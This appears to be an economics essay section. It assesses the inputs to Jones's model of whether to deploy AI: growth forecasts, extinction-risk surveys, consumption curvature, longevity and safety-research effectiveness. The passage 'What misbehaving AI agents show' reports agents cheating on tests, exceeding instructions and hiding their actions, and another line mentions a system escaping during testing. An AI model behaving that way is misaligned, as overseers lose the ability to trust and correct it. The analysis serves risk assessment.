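To match the planner's choice, a regulator needs to know how much AI adds to growth, how likely it is to kill everyone, how quickly extra consumption loses value, how far AI lengthens lives, and how much safety work reduces the danger. Researchers published much new evidence on these inputs in 2025 and 2026, but most of the plausible ranges are still wide enough to reverse the planner's decision.

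### Growth

Jones assumes that AI would raise growth to 10 percent a year. Advanced economies have grown about 2 percent a year for the past two decades, and the United States last had ten years of growth above 3.5 percent in 1992–2001. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ended in February 2026, 69 economists expected the American economy to grow 2.5 percent in 2050. If AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive by 2030, they expected 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. They gave that scenario a 14 percent chance.

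AI experts in the same survey expected 5.3 percent in the rapid scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. A panel surveyed in summer 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gave a similar figure of 5 percent for advanced economies. The panel's median expert saw a one in ten chance of 10 percent or more. Jones's figure is therefore optimistic even for the rapid scenario, which is itself optimistic.

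The table shows the largest one-time extinction risk that Jones's planner would accept at different growth rates, assuming that growth without AI is 2 percent and that AI does not lengthen lives. Faster growth begins immediately in every row except the fifth, and it lasts forever in all of them.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 3.5% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
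| 5% | 18% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 10%, but only after 20 years | 28% | 5.9% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 67% | 14% | 6.3% |

With γ = 2, a 20-year wait for fast growth lowers the acceptable risk more than halving the growth rate does. Jones's recent work gives a reason to expect such a wait. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is essential, so the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back everything else. If AI did a share s of the economy's work with infinite productivity, output would rise by a factor of

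(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2 percent, and with Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, by less than 1 percent. Unlimited AI labor in all cognitive work, a third of the economy, would raise GDP by less than a fifth. AI research can therefore speed up enormously before consumption does.

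Jones and Tonetti find that growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and is close to 10 percent by 2040. In their model, growth eventually explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The historical rate, 1.7 percent, is so close to that threshold that the very long run is almost impossible to predict. They measured the historical rate by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

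They also cite two estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over the next decade. Acemoglu expects less than 0.1 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculate 0.7. Even if these gains lasted forever and went entirely to consumption, a planner with γ = 2 would accept a one-time risk of only about 0.2 percent for the smaller gain and 1.1 percent for the larger.

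Other forecasts are far higher. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, expecting automation to happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model two feedback loops: advances in one field of research speed up others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes output infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

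The disagreement is mainly about how soon machines will take over the last essential human tasks. Past data can't settle that, but the timing of the danger may not depend on it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may delay the gains while bringing the risks forward, because someone with a superhuman hacking system needs to break only one essential part of the economy. A planner who faces the danger now and gets the growth decades later should use the fifth row of the table rather than the fourth.

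### The chance of catastrophe

The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

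A planner facing a one-time gamble should act on the mean estimate of the risk rather than the median. The median researcher's estimate is almost exactly at the 4.9 percent cutoff for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, and the mean is more than three times as high. However, the question researchers answered also covers disempowerment, which might leave people alive and reasonably well off, while Jones's models count only extinction.

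Small changes in wording also shift the answers. Another 661 researchers in the survey estimated the chance that the same outcome would happen because people could not control AI. Their median was 10 percent, twice as high, although losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause it. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

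The estimates also depend on who is asked. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey got a question about extinction, so the answers don't come only from people who chose to discuss it. But just 15 percent of the invited researchers took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard, and the median answer was about 50 percent. Kauk asked 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent, with much less disagreement. The language models had probably learned from published polls, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

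None of these figures is a yearly hazard. Somebody who put 5 percent into Jones's model as an annual risk would be assuming a 99 percent chance of extinction within a century. To turn a total probability P over T years into a constant hazard, the planner uses

δ = −ln(1 − P)/T.

A 5 percent chance spread over 100 years is 0.05 percent a year, a twentieth of the risk in Jones's main example. If all the risk fell within ten years, it would be 0.5 percent a year. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expects AGI by 2050. If the risk began only then, a 5 percent chance by 2100 would mean no risk until 2050 and 0.1 percent a year afterwards.

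Forecasts with dates make the conversion easier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period.

| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Yearly hazard since the previous date, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
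| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 0.1% |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated as if one person had given all the medians. Still, it shows danger continuing for decades after very capable AI arrives, which fits the model with a yearly hazard better than the model with a single gamble.

Under these forecasts, the planner is close to indifferent about deploying AI. Suppose γ is 2, the discount rate is 2 percent, and AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent. A year of faster growth adds 3 percent to all later consumption, which is worth 0.03 × 25 = 0.75 in discounted utility, but it risks losing a future worth 325. The planner therefore accepts a yearly extinction risk of up to 0.75/325, or 0.23 percent, which is only slightly above the 0.2 percent in the table. However, the forecasts cover any catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of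 humanity. If most such catastrophes would leave the great majority of people alive, the extinction risk is much lower and the planner should go ahead.

Forecasts also vary widely around the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. With γ = 2, Jones's planner would refuse a one-time gamble with a 20 percent risk even for infinite consumption, unless AI also lengthened lives. If the risk were 0.12 percent, growth of 2.5 percent would be enough for the planner to accept.

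### What misbehaving AI agents show

Today's AI agents sometimes cheat on tests, exceed their instructions or hide what they have done, which shows that training doesn't reliably give AI the goals its developers intended. How much this should raise an estimate of extinction risk depends on how likely the same behavior would be if AI were going to turn out safe.

Suppose a planner puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent, then learns of incidents in which models cheated or deceived people. If such incidents were certain to happen in a world heading for catastrophe but had only a 50 percent chance of happening in a safe one, seeing them would raise the planner's estimate to 9.5 percent. If they had an 80 percent chance of happening in a safe world, the estimate would rise only to 6.2 percent. The second case seems closer to the truth for ordinary cheating, because imperfect software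 makes mistakes whether or not it will ever be able to take over. Deception that persisted as models improved, despite attempts to remove it, would be stronger evidence of danger.

In Growiec and Prettner's tree of scenarios, misbehavior is evidence mainly about whether an AI's goals are wrong and whether people can correct them. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could take control of the world's main decisions.

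### How fast extra consumption loses value

Economists usually estimate γ from how people shift spending between years when interest rates change. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, cites 2,735 such estimates collected by Tomáš Havránek and colleagues. The average estimate for the United States implies a γ of about 1.7. At that value, with 10 percent growth, Jones's planner accepts a one-time risk of up to 7 percent. Chen uses a γ of 4 in a model of financial markets, and that value would lower the planner's limit to 1 percent.

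These numbers measure different things. The estimates in *GATE* measure patience, while γ in financial models measures how much people dislike risking money. For a choice about extinction, the planner mostly needs to know how fast the value of a year of life rises with income. Costa and Kahn's estimates address this directly and imply a γ of 1.3 to 1.5, although Viscusi and Aldy's study suggests a value below 1.

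Even a perfect estimate of γ from today's incomes might not apply to vast gains in consumption, because nobody has observed a whole society that rich. When consumption doubles, utility rises from 6 to 6.7 if γ is 1 and to 6.6 if γ is 1.5, a difference that would be hard to detect in data. When consumption rises a hundredfold, utility reaches 10.6 if γ is 1 but only 7.8 if γ is 1.5.

γ may also change along the way. *GATE* reports that people in richer countries are more willing to shift spending over time, which implies a lower γ. If the same pattern held within a country as it grew richer, γ would fall from 1.7 to about 1.4 when income doubled, and to about 1 after three doublings. Utility might then have no ceiling after all, and the planner would accept far more risk. But rich and poor countries differ in many other ways, such as how many people own shares, so this is a shaky extrapolation.

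Surveys of happiness, by contrast, fit a high γ. Average life satisfaction around the world was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 and has barely moved in over a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it to reach only 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040, even with rapid AI progress. This evidence is weak because a scale that stops at 10 cannot record unlimited gains, and people may raise their standards as they get richer.

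### Longer lives

AI has advanced medical science, but nobody has yet traced a fall in any country's death rate to it. The best-known success, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. Those predictions can save lives only after somebody uses them to develop a treatment, tests it and delivers it to patients.

The expected gains are large but slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The same panel expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. That difference is under 2 percent of current annual deaths worldwide. Several forecasters doubted that new treatments would matter most, because poverty and weak health systems already keep existing ones from many patients.

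Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate. In the model, people die at the same rate at every age, so this doubles life expectancy, a much larger gain than halving real death rates would bring. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult age, so halving them at every age would postpone death by only about eight years. The extra ten years that experts expect from rapid AI would require death rates to fall by more than half.

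Suppose a 40-year-old has 40 years left, discounts at 1 percent and could gain ten more at the end. They would accept a one-time risk of death of up to 16 percent, compared with about 25 percent under Jones's assumption that mortality halves. Even 16 percent is too high for most people alive now, because the forecast is for 2100. A planner who discounts at 2 percent gives welfare in 2100 less than a quarter of the weight of welfare today. Longer lives remain one of the best reasons to accept some risk, but the forecasts don't support Jones's highest cutoffs.

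### What safety research achieves

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of extinction. On a slide listing the economic model's values, Jones puts a question mark beside the effectiveness of safety spending. Researchers can measure whether a training method makes an AI system cheat less often in tests. But a method that halves cheating might remove most of the danger or none of it, depending on whether it also works on stronger systems that can detect when someone is watching.

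Expert opinion is the nearest substitute. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody acts over the next five years. The number fell to 5 when they assumed practical precautions, according to the University of Queensland (2026).

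That suggests precautions help a lot, but it doesn't give the missing number. A risk that falls from 11 to 9 percent drops off the list just as one that falls from 50 to 1 percent does, and none of these catastrophes has to come close to extinction. The ratings are also hard to reconcile with other forecasts. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85 percent. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a single AI event killing 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2031 at no more than 25 percent. Overlapping risks and losses that build up gradually could explain part of the gap.

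The best safety budget depends heavily on how much safety work achieves, which is unknown, so small experiments that measure this may be worth more than a better estimate of γ.

### Which model fits AI today?

In Jones's simple model, the planner turns AI on for everyone and later turns it off. But people already depend on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up chatbots for a month. Several companies and governments also make their own decisions about AI, and they can restrict the use of a system without limiting its capabilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on the market.

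Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model comes closer, because it separates the level of technology from how much of it society uses. In their simulation, halving use removes three quarters of the danger. A reduction that large is plausible for misuse, such as an attack on a virology lab, because an attacker needs access to the system. But restricting customers doesn't prevent a system from escaping while its developer is still testing it. If half of today's danger came from development alone, halving use would remove only 37.5 percent of the total.

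Acemoglu and Lensman's model is better suited to deciding where to use existing AI, because the harms differ between sectors and society can learn about many of them before they become irreversible. However, their planner starts with no adoption, whereas AI is often already in use, so the practical question is often whether to withdraw it from a sector. Jones's model, which treats the decision as a single gamble, is a better guide to whether to build a much more capable system, but it needs a continuing hazard added if the system stays dangerous after launch. Only the race models include rival developers, who may go ahead whatever one planner decides.

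### The inputs side by side

Unless the table says otherwise, the cutoffs are for a one-time gamble with γ = 2, without longer lives.

| Input | Value in the models | Current evidence | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with AI | 10% a year | Economists expect 2.5%, AI experts about 5% if progress is rapid; some models explode | Cutoff of 0.8% at 2.5% growth, 3.2% at 5% and 4.9% at 10% |
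| Extinction risk | 1% or 2% a year in the simple model | Researchers' median is 5% in total and their mean 16%, including disempowerment | At 10% growth, the median is near the cutoff and the mean far above it |
| Curvature γ | 1 to 3 | Mostly 1.3 to 1.7, with some estimates below 1 and a finance model at 4 | At 10% growth, cutoff of 36% at γ = 1, 7% at 1.7 and 1% at 4 |
| Mortality | Death rate halves and lives double in length | No measured fall yet; ten more years of life expected by 2100 | Cutoff of about 25% for Jones's halving, 16% for ten more years, less if they come late |
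| Effect of safety work | A year's GDP removes half of the removable risk | Expert judgment only | Best spending ranges from zero to a substantial share of GDP |
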